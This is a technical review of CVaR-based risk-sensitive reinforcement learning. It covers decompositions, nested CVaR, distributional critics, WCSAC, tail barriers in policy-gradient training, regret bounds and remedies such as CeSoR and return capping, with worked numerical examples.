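Bäuerle and Ott tested their method on a gambling problem in which a player starts with 5 units and plays five games, each with an 80% chance of winning the stake. They computed the best betting policy for several tail fractions and simulated each policy 100,000 times. The table gives the average final capital over the worst share of runs, with the paper's confidence levels converted to tail fractions.

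| Policy optimised for | Worst 88% | Worst 51% | Worst 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.88 (bets everything) | 36.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| α = 0.51 | 17.65 | 12.31 | 0.00 |
| α = 0.08 | 5.94 | 5.90 | 5.36 |
| α = 0.025 (never bets) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

A policy that is optimal for the worst half of runs can still lose everything in the worst 8%, so a training result at one tail fraction is weak evidence of how the policy performs at another.

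Muni and colleagues give two reasons why the method is hard to use for learning. First, the agent gets no signal until the episode ends, even when the original task gives a reward at every step. Second, if the program allows only bounded value functions, as practical programs do, repeated updates converge to a useless solution in which the value is zero everywhere. To fix these problems, they give the agent a reward at each step equal to the reduction in max(0, m). With t = 20, the agent that earns 20 on the first step receives the full reward of 20 immediately. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting shortfall minus the final one, so the best policy stays the same, and the updates now converge to the correct values.

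Changing α changes only the starting value of m, so one trained value function can serve every tail fraction. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) uses the same structure to solve the task for every starting budget and then choose the best one.

### Tracking a risk level instead of a total

A running total can take any value, and many researchers considered it too expensive to track. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proposed to track a risk level y between 0 and 1. Their method takes the worst-case weights of the dual form, capped at 1/α for a whole episode, and spreads them over its steps. At each step an imagined adversary multiplies the probability of each next state by a weight ξ, which may be at most 1/y, and the risk level there becomes y × ξ. For example, if α = 0.1 and the adversary puts a weight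 of 5 on some state, the level in that state is 0.5 and later weights can at most double a probability. For costs and a fixed policy,

CVaR at level y = max over ξ of the average of ξ × (CVaR at level y × ξ from the next state),

plus the cost of the current step. The weights ξ must average 1.

This equation is correct. To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues modified it to choose the best action at every step, which seemed to produce optimal policies for every α in one computation. Several later algorithms relied on this result, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles.

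*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) refuted it with an example with a single decision. An episode starts in state A or state B with equal chance. State B always returns 10. In state A the agent can take a safe return of 0, or gamble for −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. At α = 0.5 the safe policy has a CVaR of 0. The gambling policy returns −50 in 20% of episodes and 10 in 50%, so the average over its worst half is −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

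The error comes from the order of moves. The adversary divides the total weight between A and B, with these results:

| Weight on state A | Value if the agent gambles | Value if it plays safe | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

In practice, the agent fixes its policy first, and the adversary then picks the weight that hurts that policy most, which is 0.4 against the gamble and 1 against safe play. The decomposition reverses this order and lets the agent see the weight before acting, so the adversary can't push the value below 4. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help. The two actions tie at a weight of 0.6, so the program may even return the gamble, whose true CVaR is −14.

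Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, attribute the failure to conflicting risk levels. In the example, a weight of 0.6 gives state A a level of 0.6, where the computed policy may play safe. But the worst weighting for safe play puts all the weight on A, which requires a level of 1 there, and at level 1 the computed policy gambles. No single assignment of levels fits both the policy's actions and its true worst case. They prove that the computed value equals the true CVaR when a consistent assignment exists and overestimates it otherwise.

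They also disprove the hope that one policy would work for every α. In a related example, starting from α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 leads to the same state with the same risk level of 0.5, but each starting α requires a different action there. The decomposition is still valid for evaluating a fixed policy that ignores the risk level. Hau and colleagues also confirm that their result does not affect the running-total method.

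### Nested CVaR changes the objective

Another option is to replace static CVaR with an objective that suits step-by-step learning, an approach Ruszczyński developed in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2010). Nested CVaR, which many papers call dynamic CVaR, works backwards from the end of the episode. The value of a state is the CVaR of the sum of the next reward and the next state's value, which is itself a CVaR. This measure is time-consistent and has a Bellman equation, but *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) notes that static measures are often easier to interpret.

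Nested CVaR can be extremely pessimistic, and more so in longer episodes. Under static CVaR, the product of the weights along an episode is at most 1/α. Nested CVaR allows a weight of up to 1/α at every step, so the product over H steps can reach α^(−H). At α = 0.1, that is 100 after two steps and ten billion after ten.

Suppose each of 100 steps independently has a 10% chance of costing 1. The mean episode cost is 10, and the average over the worst tenth of episodes is about 15. Nested CVaR is 100, the cost of an episode in which every step goes wrong. The probability of such an episode is 10^(−100).

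Nested CVaR, which applies CVaR at each step, isn't a safe upper bound on static CVaR, which applies it to the total cost of an episode. Suppose 10% of episodes reach a state that always costs 0.5, and the rest reach a state that costs 1 with 5% probability and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.1, both states have a CVaR of 0.5, so nested CVaR is 0.5. But the worst 10% of episodes are made up of the 4.5% of all episodes that cost 1 and another 5.5% that cost 0.5, so static CVaR is 0.725. Lim and Malik also give examples of both overestimates and underestimates.

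### Critics that predict a whole distribution

A distributional critic predicts the distribution of future returns for each action, for instance as 100 quantiles, whereas an ordinary critic predicts only the average. Several methods estimate CVaR directly from this distribution and choose the action with the highest estimate in each state. Lim and Malik prove that this rule can miss both the static and the nested optimum.

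A two-step example with α = 0.2 illustrates their argument. With probability 0.7, the first step gives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise the reward is 0, and the agent chooses between a certain 0.05 and a second draw with the same odds. The second draw fails 30% of the time, so its CVaR at that point is 0 and the step-by-step rule chooses the 0.05. The static CVaR, which is the mean return over the worst 20% of episodes, is then 0.05. If the agent took the second draw instead, only 9% of episodes would return 0, and the static CVaR would be (0.09 × 0 + 0.11 × 1)/0.2 = 0.55.

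If the agent instead chooses at the start between a certain 0.05 and committing to both draws, the critic predicts the full distribution of the two draws, and the rule correctly selects them. But under nested CVaR, first the second draw and then the whole gamble is worth 0, so taking the certain 0.05 is optimal. The rule therefore doesn't optimise nested CVaR either.

A simple test shows the same excess of caution. Over three steps, the agent chooses between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a safer one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. The riskier reward is better for whole episodes when α is above about 0.63, but better on the last step alone only when α is above about 0.83. Between those values, the per-step rule wrongly chooses the safer reward because it doesn't account for good and bad luck partly canceling over three steps.

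Lim and Malik keep the distributional critic but choose actions by their expected shortfall below a threshold, which the program updates after every reward, as Bäuerle and Ott do. They optimised CVaR at α = 0.25 on the Atari game Asterix, using three seeds, each trained for 30 million steps. Their rule gave a better CVaR overall than the per-step rule, which did worse than ordinary training on both the mean and CVaR. They caution that longer training might change this result.

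The guarantee for the new rule is that the optimal policy's distribution is a fixed point of the update under certain conditions, one of which is that the best action depends only on the state. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects that nobody has shown that the update converges to this fixed point. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, add that the rule's behaviour is generally unknown while the policy is suboptimal. After short training a policy is usually still suboptimal, so the theory gives little reason to expect its tail to have improved yet.

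### A constraint on the predicted cost

The Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, or WCSAC, by Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, limits the CVaR of cost instead of its mean. One network predicts the mean Q of the future cost and another predicts its variance V. If future cost follows a normal distribution, its CVaR is

Γ = Q + k√V,

where k is the height of the standard normal density at its α-quantile, divided by α. At α = 0.1 this is 0.1755/0.1 = 1.755. At α = 0.5 it is 0.80, and it falls to 0 at α = 1.

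The policy maximises predicted reward minus κΓ, where κ is a penalty multiplier. Training adjusts κ as in ordinary constrained methods, but compares Γ, rather than the mean, with the limit.

The constraint rests on a prediction that differs from the CVaR of episode cost in three respects.

The critic estimates a discounted total cost, but evaluation uses the undiscounted total. Yang and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99, a cost limit of 15 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. With that discount factor, a cost 100 steps ahead is weighted at 37%, and one 500 steps ahead at less than 1%. A policy that incurs a steady cost of 0.15 per step has a discounted total of 15, exactly at the limit, but an undiscounted total of 150 over 1,000 steps. If all the cost came in the first few steps, the two totals would be nearly equal.

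The critic estimates future cost from the current state and ignores the cost the episode has already incurred. It therefore gives the same estimate for an episode that has used up its budget as for one in the same state that has cost nothing. This is the running-total problem again.

In the earlier example, with 90 harmless episodes and ten with a loss of 100, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. The normal-curve formula gives a CVaR of 10 + 1.755 × 30 ≈ 63, but the true CVaR is 100.

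WCSAC can still reduce the cost of the worst episodes. Yang and colleagues ran 300 test episodes for each method in a simulated navigation task. The version with a limit on mean cost had an average cost of 14.3, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 141.8. WCSAC at α = 0.1 reduced these figures to 1.4 and 14.3. Its return was also lower, at −0.43 against 0.27, so the comparison does not show a reduction in cost at the same return. In both cases, the worst tenth accounts for nearly all of the cost, a pattern that a normal curve describes badly.

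### What happens to the tail in longer episodes

Suppose that the costs of separate steps are nearly independent, each with standard deviation σ. The total over H steps then has a standard deviation of σ√H, and the average cost per step has σ/√H. For large H the average is roughly normal, so at α = 0.1

CVaR of the average cost ≈ mean + 1.755σ/√H.

The average cost per step in the worst tenth of episodes exceeds the mean by 0.176σ when episodes last H = 100 steps and by 0.018σ when H = 10,000, where σ is the standard deviation of the cost of a single step. If each step has a 10% chance of a cost of 1, and otherwise costs nothing, then σ = 0.3. The mean is 0.1 per step, and the worst tenth of episodes averages about 0.153 at 100 steps and 0.105 at 10,000. The gap in total cost grows from about 5 to 53, but the mean total grows from 10 to 1,000, so at 10,000 steps the worst episodes are hardly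 different from typical ones. A CVaR objective then favours almost the same behaviour as the mean, and training on it may look ineffective because there is little to improve in the worst episodes that training on the mean would not also improve.

Averaging over steps doesn't cancel the effect of a condition that lasts for much of an episode. A floor that is slippery for the whole run, for example, makes every step worse. Suppose the average cost rate varies between episodes with standard deviation s, again roughly normally. The excess becomes 1.755 × √(s² + σ²/H), which never falls below 1.755s. With σ = 0.3 and s = 0.05, it is 0.102 at 100 steps and 0.088 at 10,000.

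Bad luck that lasts for a while and then passes has a weaker effect. If costs come in independent blocks of 100 identical steps, an episode of 10,000 steps averages out only as well as 100 independent steps would. Irreversible failures are worse, since a robot that falls over early and cannot get up may incur a cost on every remaining step. The normal approximation is also inaccurate for very rare, very large costs, which a typical episode may not contain.

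Short episodes have the opposite problem of hiding harm that comes late. Suppose a robot has a 0.02% chance of breaking at each step, at a one-off cost of 100. About 7.7% of 400-step episodes include a break, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is 77. At 1,000 steps the share is 18% and CVaR is 100. If the motor overheats only after 600 steps of use, overheating will never appear in a 400-step test, however many episodes it includes. Ending the episode at a crash can also make a policy look safer, because the steps that would have followed add no cost. A policy that crashes sooner may then have a lower total cost unless the crash itself carries a large enough penalty.

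### CVaR of single steps

A machine that runs indefinitely may have no natural episodes over which to total costs. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) minimises the CVaR of the cost of a single step once the system has settled into its long-run behaviour. The tail is then the worst fraction of steps, so the measure doesn't shrink towards the mean as the run gets longer. The algorithm learns from one continuous run, updating an estimate of VaR, a critic and the policy after every step. The proof that the policy converges is local, so it applies only once the policy is close enough to a suitable solution.

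Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot distinguish isolated costly steps from clusters of them. For example, two systems could each have a cost of 1 on a tenth of all steps, with each run divided into episodes of 100 steps. In the first system, the costly steps occur independently. In the second, one episode in ten is costly at every step, and this is clear from the episode's first step.

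| Measure (α = 0.1) | Costly steps scattered | One episode in ten costly throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | 10 | 10 |
| Static CVaR of episode cost | about 15 | 100 |
| Nested CVaR of episode cost | 100 | 100 |
| Long-run CVaR of step cost | 1 | 1 |

Only static CVaR differs between the two systems. That difference may not matter for a factory that pays for each bad hour separately, but it matters a great deal if each episode is one patient's treatment, because a method that lowers the long-run measure could leave the patients with the worst outcomes no better off.

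## Why short training gives little tail signal

Training can raise static CVaR only by changing what happens in the worst episodes, and a short run contains few of them. If training makes T updates with N episodes each, about αNT episodes fall in the tail. A run of 200 episodes, the length Silva used, has about 20 tail episodes at α = 0.1 and 10 at α = 0.05. In a maze experiment by Greenberg and colleagues, 250 updates of 400 episodes each gave about 5,000 tail episodes at α = 0.05, but their CVaR training, which ignored all the good episodes, still failed.

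### Counting the episodes that matter

The standard estimator uses at most ⌈αN⌉ − 1 episodes from each batch of N, so it doesn't use every tail episode. The amount of signal from the same 200 episodes at α = 0.1 can therefore vary greatly with batch size.

| Division of 200 episodes | Updates | Useful episodes per update | Useful episodes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 batches of 8 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
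| 10 batches of 20 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 batches of 50 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 batch of 200 | 1 | 19 | 19 |

With a fixed budget of episodes, larger batches waste less of the tail but leave fewer updates. Greenberg and colleagues express this trade-off with a general convergence bound. The average squared size of the CVaR gradient, which approaches zero as training settles, is at most the sum of two terms. One is inversely proportional to the number of updates and the other to αN, so under a fixed budget, reducing one increases the other.

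A short training run may never include a rare hazard. If an event occurs in a fraction p of episodes, the probability that a batch of N episodes doesn't include it is (1 − p)^N. For p = 1%, the probability is 92% for a batch of eight and about 2% for a batch of 400. A run of 200 episodes has a 13% chance of never including the event. It takes about 300 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% event at least once, and about 3,000 for an event ten times rarer.

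The policy also learns little from seeing the event once. The standard estimator multiplies the score of every action in the episode by the same factor, so after an accident in a 500-step episode it makes all 500 actions less likely, including those that had nothing to do with the accident. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, give this as one reason why the estimator performs poorly in practice. It must average over many accidents to distinguish the relevant action from the rest.

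Methods that limit the probability of exceeding a cost budget also get little signal. Tangri and Calliess point out that an indicator equal to 1 when an episode exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise gives a very sparse signal, which becomes less stable as violations become rarer.

Having many tail episodes over a whole run doesn't guarantee success either. Greenberg and colleagues trained a simulated car to follow an erratic driver, with α = 0.01 and 500 updates of 400 episodes. About 2,000 episodes fell in the tail, but each update had only four, of which at most three had a non-zero factor. Training with the standard CVaR gradient produced a worse CVaR than training on the mean.

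### A shortage of bad episodes and a shortage of good ones

The estimate of the tail is noisy when there are too few bad episodes. More episodes, larger batches or a simulator that produces more hazards can reduce the noise.

CVaR training can also lack good episodes to learn from, because it discards every episode with a return above VaR. At α = 0.05, that is 95% of episodes. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. It also happens outside robotics, in optimal stopping, where the task is to choose when to stop a random process and collect its current reward. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) notes that runs with rewards above the batch quantile get zero weight.

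Discarding successes matters more when there are many actions, because the probability taken from one failing action can go mostly to others that fail. Suppose a policy chooses among ten routes with equal probability, and only one reaches the goal. If an update takes 9 percentage points from the worst route and spreads them evenly over the other nine, 8 of those points go to routes that also fail. An ordinary update on all ten would directly raise the probability of the successful route. With only two actions, avoiding failure is enough to find the better one, since making one less likely makes the other more likely.

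One reason to ignore high returns is that a cautious policy shouldn't copy a risky action that happened to succeed. The return alone doesn't show whether an episode went well because the agent acted well or because conditions were easy. Mead and colleagues argue that early in training some high returns probably do come from better actions, because the policy is still trying many different things. If so, ignoring successes does the most harm at the start, which is when a short run does all its learning.

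### The tail changes as the policy improves

A CVaR objective with a fixed α emphasizes different problems early and late in training. Suppose a robot must climb a staircase with one loose step, and 2% of the robots that reach the stairs fall on that step. Early in training, the robot falls before reaching the stairs in 90% of episodes and on the loose step in 0.2%, so the step causes about one fall in 450. After long training, the robot falls before the stairs in 1% of episodes and on the step in about 2%, so the step causes about two falls in three.

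If all falls lower the return by about the same amount, CVaR training at α = 0.1 teaches walking first and how to handle the loose step only much later. On average, 200 early episodes would include less than one fall on the loose step. Training on the mean also teaches walking, and it learns from every episode. Comparing the two objectives after a short run may therefore show mainly which one teaches walking faster, and little about how either handles rare hazards.

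Hazards can account for the tail before incompetence does. In Greenberg and colleagues' maze, the worst episodes came from hazards at first and later from the agent's failure to get anywhere.

### The Guarded Maze

The Guarded Maze is an 8-by-8 grid with a fixed target that an agent can reach by a short path or a long one. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes points from the agent. The number of points taken follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 32, so it is usually moderate but sometimes very large. An agent that never reaches the target and never meets the guard gets a return of exactly −32, however close it came to the target.

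Crossing the zone loses 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points on average, fewer than the long path loses through its extra steps, so the short path has the better mean. The long path has the better CVaR at α = 0.05 because it avoids the large penalties.

Greenberg and colleagues trained a policy with the standard CVaR gradient. At the start, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short path and about 10% by the long one. In a batch of 400, about 56 episodes would include a payment to the guard. Between a third and a half of those payments would be large enough to push the return below −32, depending on how many steps the agent had taken. Episodes with guard payments therefore probably made up most or all of the 20 episodes in the first tail, and the policy correctly learned to avoid the short path.

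Long-path episodes became more common as a result and reached about half of a batch around the 15th update. None was ever among the worst 5%, so none was used in an update. From about the tenth update, the worst 5% of most batches consisted entirely of episodes in which the agent went nowhere and the return was −32, and the estimated gradient was zero. By the 30th batch, about 90% of episodes had that return. Greenberg and colleagues attribute most of the later changes in the policy to momentum, a feature of the Adam optimizer that keeps applying an average of past gradients.

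The final policies compare as follows on test episodes.

| Training method | Mean return | CVaR (α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| Distributional critic, trained for CVaR | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR, the remedy proposed by Greenberg and colleagues | 2 | −7 |

CVaR training improved the tail from −63 under ordinary training to −32, but it did so by producing an agent that never arrives, which fails the condition of held return. The last row shows that a policy could have a much better tail than the ordinary one with nearly the same mean. The distributional critic got stuck at the same place, so switching from a policy gradient to a critic doesn't by itself solve the problem.

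Longer training probably wouldn't have helped, since the policy was stuck after about 10 of its 250 updates. A warm start from an ordinary policy didn't help either, because that policy had already learned the short path. In Tetris, by contrast, ordinary training gave the CVaR method a useful starting point.

### Tail barriers

Greenberg and colleagues call the obstacle a β-tail barrier. A policy has one if its return quantile q(u) is the same for every u from 0 to β, which means that at least the worst fraction β of episodes all have the same return. In the 30th batch of the maze, β was about 0.9.

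If β is larger than α, the true CVaR gradient is zero, because every episode's return is at or above VaR and such episodes don't affect the update. Even a perfect estimate of the gradient would be zero.

CVaR can stay flat while the failure rate is above α. Suppose a policy in the maze fails with a return of −32 in 90% of episodes and earns 0 in the rest. Its CVaR at α = 0.05 is −32. If better training cuts failures to 50%, or even to 6%, CVaR is still −32. It starts to rise only when the failure rate drops below 5%, and at 4% it is 0.8 × (−32) = −25.6. Failures can therefore become much rarer without changing CVaR, so a report on such a task should also give the failure rate.

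Barriers are likely wherever rewards take only a few values or all failures get the same score. Luo and Delage observe that researchers often overlook the vanishing gradient because they assume continuous rewards, for which exact ties have probability zero. A nearly flat tail has no exact barrier, but the factors R − VaR are tiny, so learning may be very slow.

#### The chance of getting past a barrier

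A batch of N episodes can, by chance, contain fewer than αN with the barrier return. The empirical VaR then lies above the barrier, and the estimated gradient may be non-zero. Greenberg and colleagues calculate how unlikely this is.

They define blindness to success over n consecutive updates as the event that, in every one of those batches, the empirical α-quantile is no higher than the β-quantile of the policy at the start. Returns above that level then never reach the optimizer. For a policy with a β-tail barrier, where β > α, they prove

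Pr(blindness does not last for all n updates) ≤ n × exp(−2N(β − α)²).

The proof starts with a single batch. The expected share of barrier episodes is at least β, and Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely a sample average is to fall far from its expected value, bounds the probability that the share is α or lower. If the share is above α, the gradient is zero, so the policy stays the same and the next batch comes from the same distribution. Adding this bound over n updates gives the factor n.

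With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, the exponent is −32. Even over a million updates, the bound on the probability of escape is about 1.3 in 100 million. A barrier much narrower than the one in the maze is therefore enough to stop training permanently. Increasing N makes escape less likely, because a larger batch represents the barrier more accurately.

#### Small batches

The bound is often uninformative for small batches and narrow barriers. For β = 0.25 and α = 0.1, the table compares the bound for one update with the exact binomial probability that fewer than αN episodes have the barrier return.

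| Batch size N | Bound for one update | Exact probability | Updates until the bound exceeds 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70% | 10% | 2 |
| 20 | 41% | 2.4% | 3 |
| 100 | 1.1% | 0.004% | 91 |
| 400 | 0.0000015% | below 10⁻¹³ | about 66 million |

With batches of 20, a run of 100 updates has an average of 2.4 batches whose quantile lies above the barrier, and about a 91% chance of at least one. In most of these batches, exactly one episode has the barrier return, and the update makes that failure less likely. In the others, no episode has it, so the update makes the worst success less likely. One or two helpful updates in a hundred are a weak signal, but the policy isn't permanently stuck.

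With batches of eight, the quantile lies above the barrier in 10% of batches, but the policy still doesn't change because the sorting rule always gives a zero gradient for batches that small at α = 0.1. Escaping blindness as the theorem defines it is therefore not enough for learning. Small batches also have almost no chance of escaping a barrier as wide as 0.9, about 2 in 10¹⁸ per update with 20 episodes and α = 0.1.

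The theorem also assumes that a zero gradient leaves the policy unchanged. Many training programs break this assumption by using momentum, a bonus for random actions, an interpolated quantile or a baseline other than VaR. Any of these can move a policy off a barrier, though not necessarily in a useful direction. In the maze, momentum came from earlier gradients that had pushed the policy towards the barrier. The theorem also starts from a policy that already has a barrier and doesn't give the probability of reaching one.

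### How many episodes CVaR learning needs in theory

The maze failure comes from one kind of update, so a better algorithm might need far fewer episodes. Regret bounds address how much better any algorithm could do. Regret is the gap between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of the policy used in each episode, summed over K training episodes. The results below are for tabular tasks with finite numbers of states (S) and actions (A), and with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They ignore logarithmic factors.

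Bastani (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first regret bound for CVaR. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* improved that bound and added a lower bound, which no algorithm can beat on every task. Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, closed most of the remaining gap between the two bounds.

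| Result | Main term of the regret | Condition on returns |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani, upper bound | (1/α) × √(S³AHK) | none |
| *Near-Minimax-Optimal*, upper bound | (1/α) × √(SAK) | none |
| *Near-Minimax-Optimal*, upper bound | √(SAK/α) | continuous, with a minimum density |
| Chen, upper bound | √(SAK/α) | none |
| *Near-Minimax-Optimal*, lower bound | √(SAK/α) | none |

Dividing the regret by K gives the average gap per episode. The lower bound implies that reducing this gap to ε takes about SA/(αε²) episodes, and an upper bound with 1/α outside the root implies about SA/(α²ε²). At α = 0.05, these counts are 20 and 400 times as large as at α = 1, where CVaR is the mean.

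The lower bound comes from pairs of actions that are hard to tell apart. Suppose one action fails with a return of 0 in 10% of episodes and another fails in 9%, and both otherwise return 1. At α = 0.1, the first has a CVaR of 0 and the second has a CVaR of 0.1. To tell them apart, a learner has to detect a one-percentage-point difference in failure rates, which takes about 7,000 episodes per action if the difference must be twice its standard error. By the same standard, detecting a difference of 0.1 in the mean between actions that succeed about half the time takes only about 200 episodes per action.

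#### Closing the gap between the bounds

The minimum-density condition in the table rules out ties in the returns, and therefore tail barriers. The original proof needed this condition to show that the algorithm's chosen threshold was close to VaR. Ties can make that impossible. For example, if a fair coin scores 0 or 1, its median is 0 under the usual definition, but the sample median is 1 about half the time, however large the sample.

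Chen's algorithm avoids locating VaR by choosing the threshold t that maximises t − (1/α) × the estimated average shortfall below t. Returns are never negative, so a threshold of 0 would score 0 and the chosen threshold must score at least 0. Its estimated average shortfall is then at most α × t, and so at most α. The shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is no larger than its mean. Apart from estimation error, the variance is therefore also at most α, as the proof requires. Episodes tied at the threshold add nothing to the shortfall, so ties do not affect this bound.

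The improvement applies to the main term for large K. Chen's full bound also includes (SAH × K^(1/4) + S²AH)/α, which still scales with 1/α. The main term dominates only when K is well above both S²A²H⁴/α² and S³AH²/α. For a small task with ten states, four actions, ten steps and α = 0.1, the larger of these is 1.6 billion episodes. With Chen's constants and a 5% chance of failure, the bound stays above K, the largest possible regret, until about three trillion episodes. The bound therefore provides no guarantee for a short run, although real algorithms may do far better than this worst case.

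For nested CVaR, which applies the risk measure at every step, the known upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed still differ. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, prove a lower bound that grows roughly as 1/α. The best upper bound reported in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) grows as 1/α². When α is so small that only the worst possible path matters, Deng and colleagues find that the number of samples needed is proportional to the number of state-action pairs (SA) divided by the smallest non-zero transition probability. If that probability is one in a thousand, training needs on the order of a thousand samples for each state-action pair, which is roughly consistent with the (1 − p)^N calculation.

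#### What carries over to neural policies

The lower bound applies to every algorithm, including one that trains a neural network, but it only shows that some hard task exists. In the hard tasks used in the proof, all the reward comes at the last step and the number of states grows exponentially with episode length, so almost nothing learned in one state helps in another. A neural policy can generalise between similar states and may need far fewer episodes on an ordinary robot task. The bound is good evidence that a smaller α makes learning harder in general, but it can't show that 200 episodes were too few for a particular task.

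The upper bounds don't transfer to the CVaR policy gradient because they apply to an algorithm that knows the reward distributions, keeps a table of observed transitions, tracks the running total and gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* suggests that the techniques would extend to tasks with linear structure, but says that extending them further is challenging because suitable bonuses are harder to guarantee.

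The bonus helps because it makes the algorithm try alternatives deliberately, whereas an algorithm that follows the CVaR gradient tries them only by chance and then discards the successes. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar idea to distributional critics. Its method shifts some predicted probability from the lowest returns to the highest possible return, and shifts more for actions the agent has seldom tried. In simulations of machine replacement, diabetes treatment and HIV treatment, the method found good CVaR policies substantially faster than simpler exploration did. The paper's convergence proof covers only the evaluation of a fixed policy, so it doesn't establish how many episodes the method needs to learn a good one.

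## Methods that draw more tail signal from each batch

At α = 0.1, the standard CVaR gradient learns from at most one episode in a batch of 20. Several newer methods raise that number without running more episodes. Some make bad episodes more common or learn from episodes the standard method discards. Others build an ordinary policy into the learner, or fit a curve to the tail so that moderately bad episodes help estimate very bad ones. Each method needs something extra, such as control of the simulator or a good guess at what the tail could become.

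### Starting risk-neutral and sampling hard conditions

Greenberg and colleagues propose CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft Risk) to fix the maze failure. It makes hard conditions more common, but early in training it lets the policy learn from good results as well as bad ones.

The first part is a schedule. At update m out of M, the policy trains on the worst fraction

α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) × m/(0.8M)).

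The risk level α′ starts near 1, where CVaR is the mean, and reaches the target α after 80% of training. Even a wide tail barrier can't block the first updates, because the tail at level α′ is wider than the barrier.

The second part is a sampler. The researcher chooses some conditions that the simulator can vary, such as how often the maze's guard is present, and describes them with an adjustable probability distribution.

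1. Run 20% of the batch under the original distribution and 80% under the altered one.
2. Estimate the α′-quantile of return from the original-distribution episodes alone.
3. Refit the altered distribution to the conditions of the worst episodes, using at least the worst 20%.
4. Apply the CVaR gradient to every episode at or below the quantile, with the usual importance-sampling weights.

If the sampler raises the chance of a guard from 20% to 60%, an episode with a guard gets a weight of 0.2/0.6, or one third, and an episode without one gets a weight of 0.8/0.4, or 2. Greenberg and colleagues limit these weights to between 1/5 and 5. The episodes from the original distribution allow the sampler to detect when other conditions become the hard ones.

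In the maze, the policy learned to take the long path only when the sampler and the schedule were combined. With only the sampler, it got stuck in the same place as under standard CVaR training. With only the schedule, its training included successful trips along the long path, but it learned the short one because the early objective is close to the mean. By the time α′ was small enough to penalise the short path, the policy had stopped trying the long one.

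CeSoR also did well on two tasks with α = 0.01. In the car-following task, its CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines'. In the other task, the agent must rent enough servers to handle user requests over an hour, and demand surges about once in 72 episodes. After 100 updates of 400 episodes, the policy from ordinary training kept four servers by default, CeSoR's kept five and added more during a surge, and the policy from standard CVaR training kept eight at all times. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 44% below that of ordinary training and 17% below that of standard CVaR training. Its mean cost was only 7% above that of ordinary training, so it nearly met the condition of held return.

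Greenberg and colleagues report the spread of results over test episodes but not over independent training runs, so CeSoR's reliability across seeds is unclear. The method also depends on choosing suitable conditions to adjust. In the server task, the sampler could raise the rate of surges but could not specify exactly one per episode, and it failed when the researchers refitted it to the worst 30% of episodes instead of the worst 20%.

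The schedule depends on the planned length of the run, so stopping early leaves the policy with the wrong objective. In the maze, α′ is still 0.88 after 25 of the 250 updates. The quantile estimate is also limited because it uses only a fifth of the batch. With 20 episodes per update, that is four episodes, the worst of which lies on average at the 20% level. No schedule could then reach a target of α = 0.05.

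### Capping high returns

Return Capping, a method from Mead and colleagues, keeps every episode but replaces any return above a cap C with C. It maximises the average capped return, E[min(R, C)], so a lucky gamble that exceeds the cap counts the same as a safe episode that just reaches it.

The batch of eight episodes in the earlier example had returns of −40, −10, 5, 12, 20, 26, 31 and 36. With a cap of 5, the last six all count as 5 and the mean is −2.5. With that mean as the baseline, the two bad episodes get factors of −37.5 and −7.5, and the other six get +7.5 each. All eight episodes therefore affect the update, whereas the standard estimator at α = 0.25 used only one.

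Maximising the average return capped at C gives a CVaR-optimal policy if C equals the VaR of the CVaR-optimal policy. The average capped return is the sum of a part from the worst fraction α of episodes and a part from the rest. No policy can make the first part larger than α times the best possible CVaR, and the second part can't exceed (1 − α)C. The CVaR-optimal policy reaches both limits, so any policy that maximises the sum must also reach both and is therefore CVaR-optimal. Because min(R, C) equals C − max(0, C − R), maximising the average capped return is the same as Bäuerle and Ott's problem of minimising the average shortfall, with the threshold in their formula set at C.

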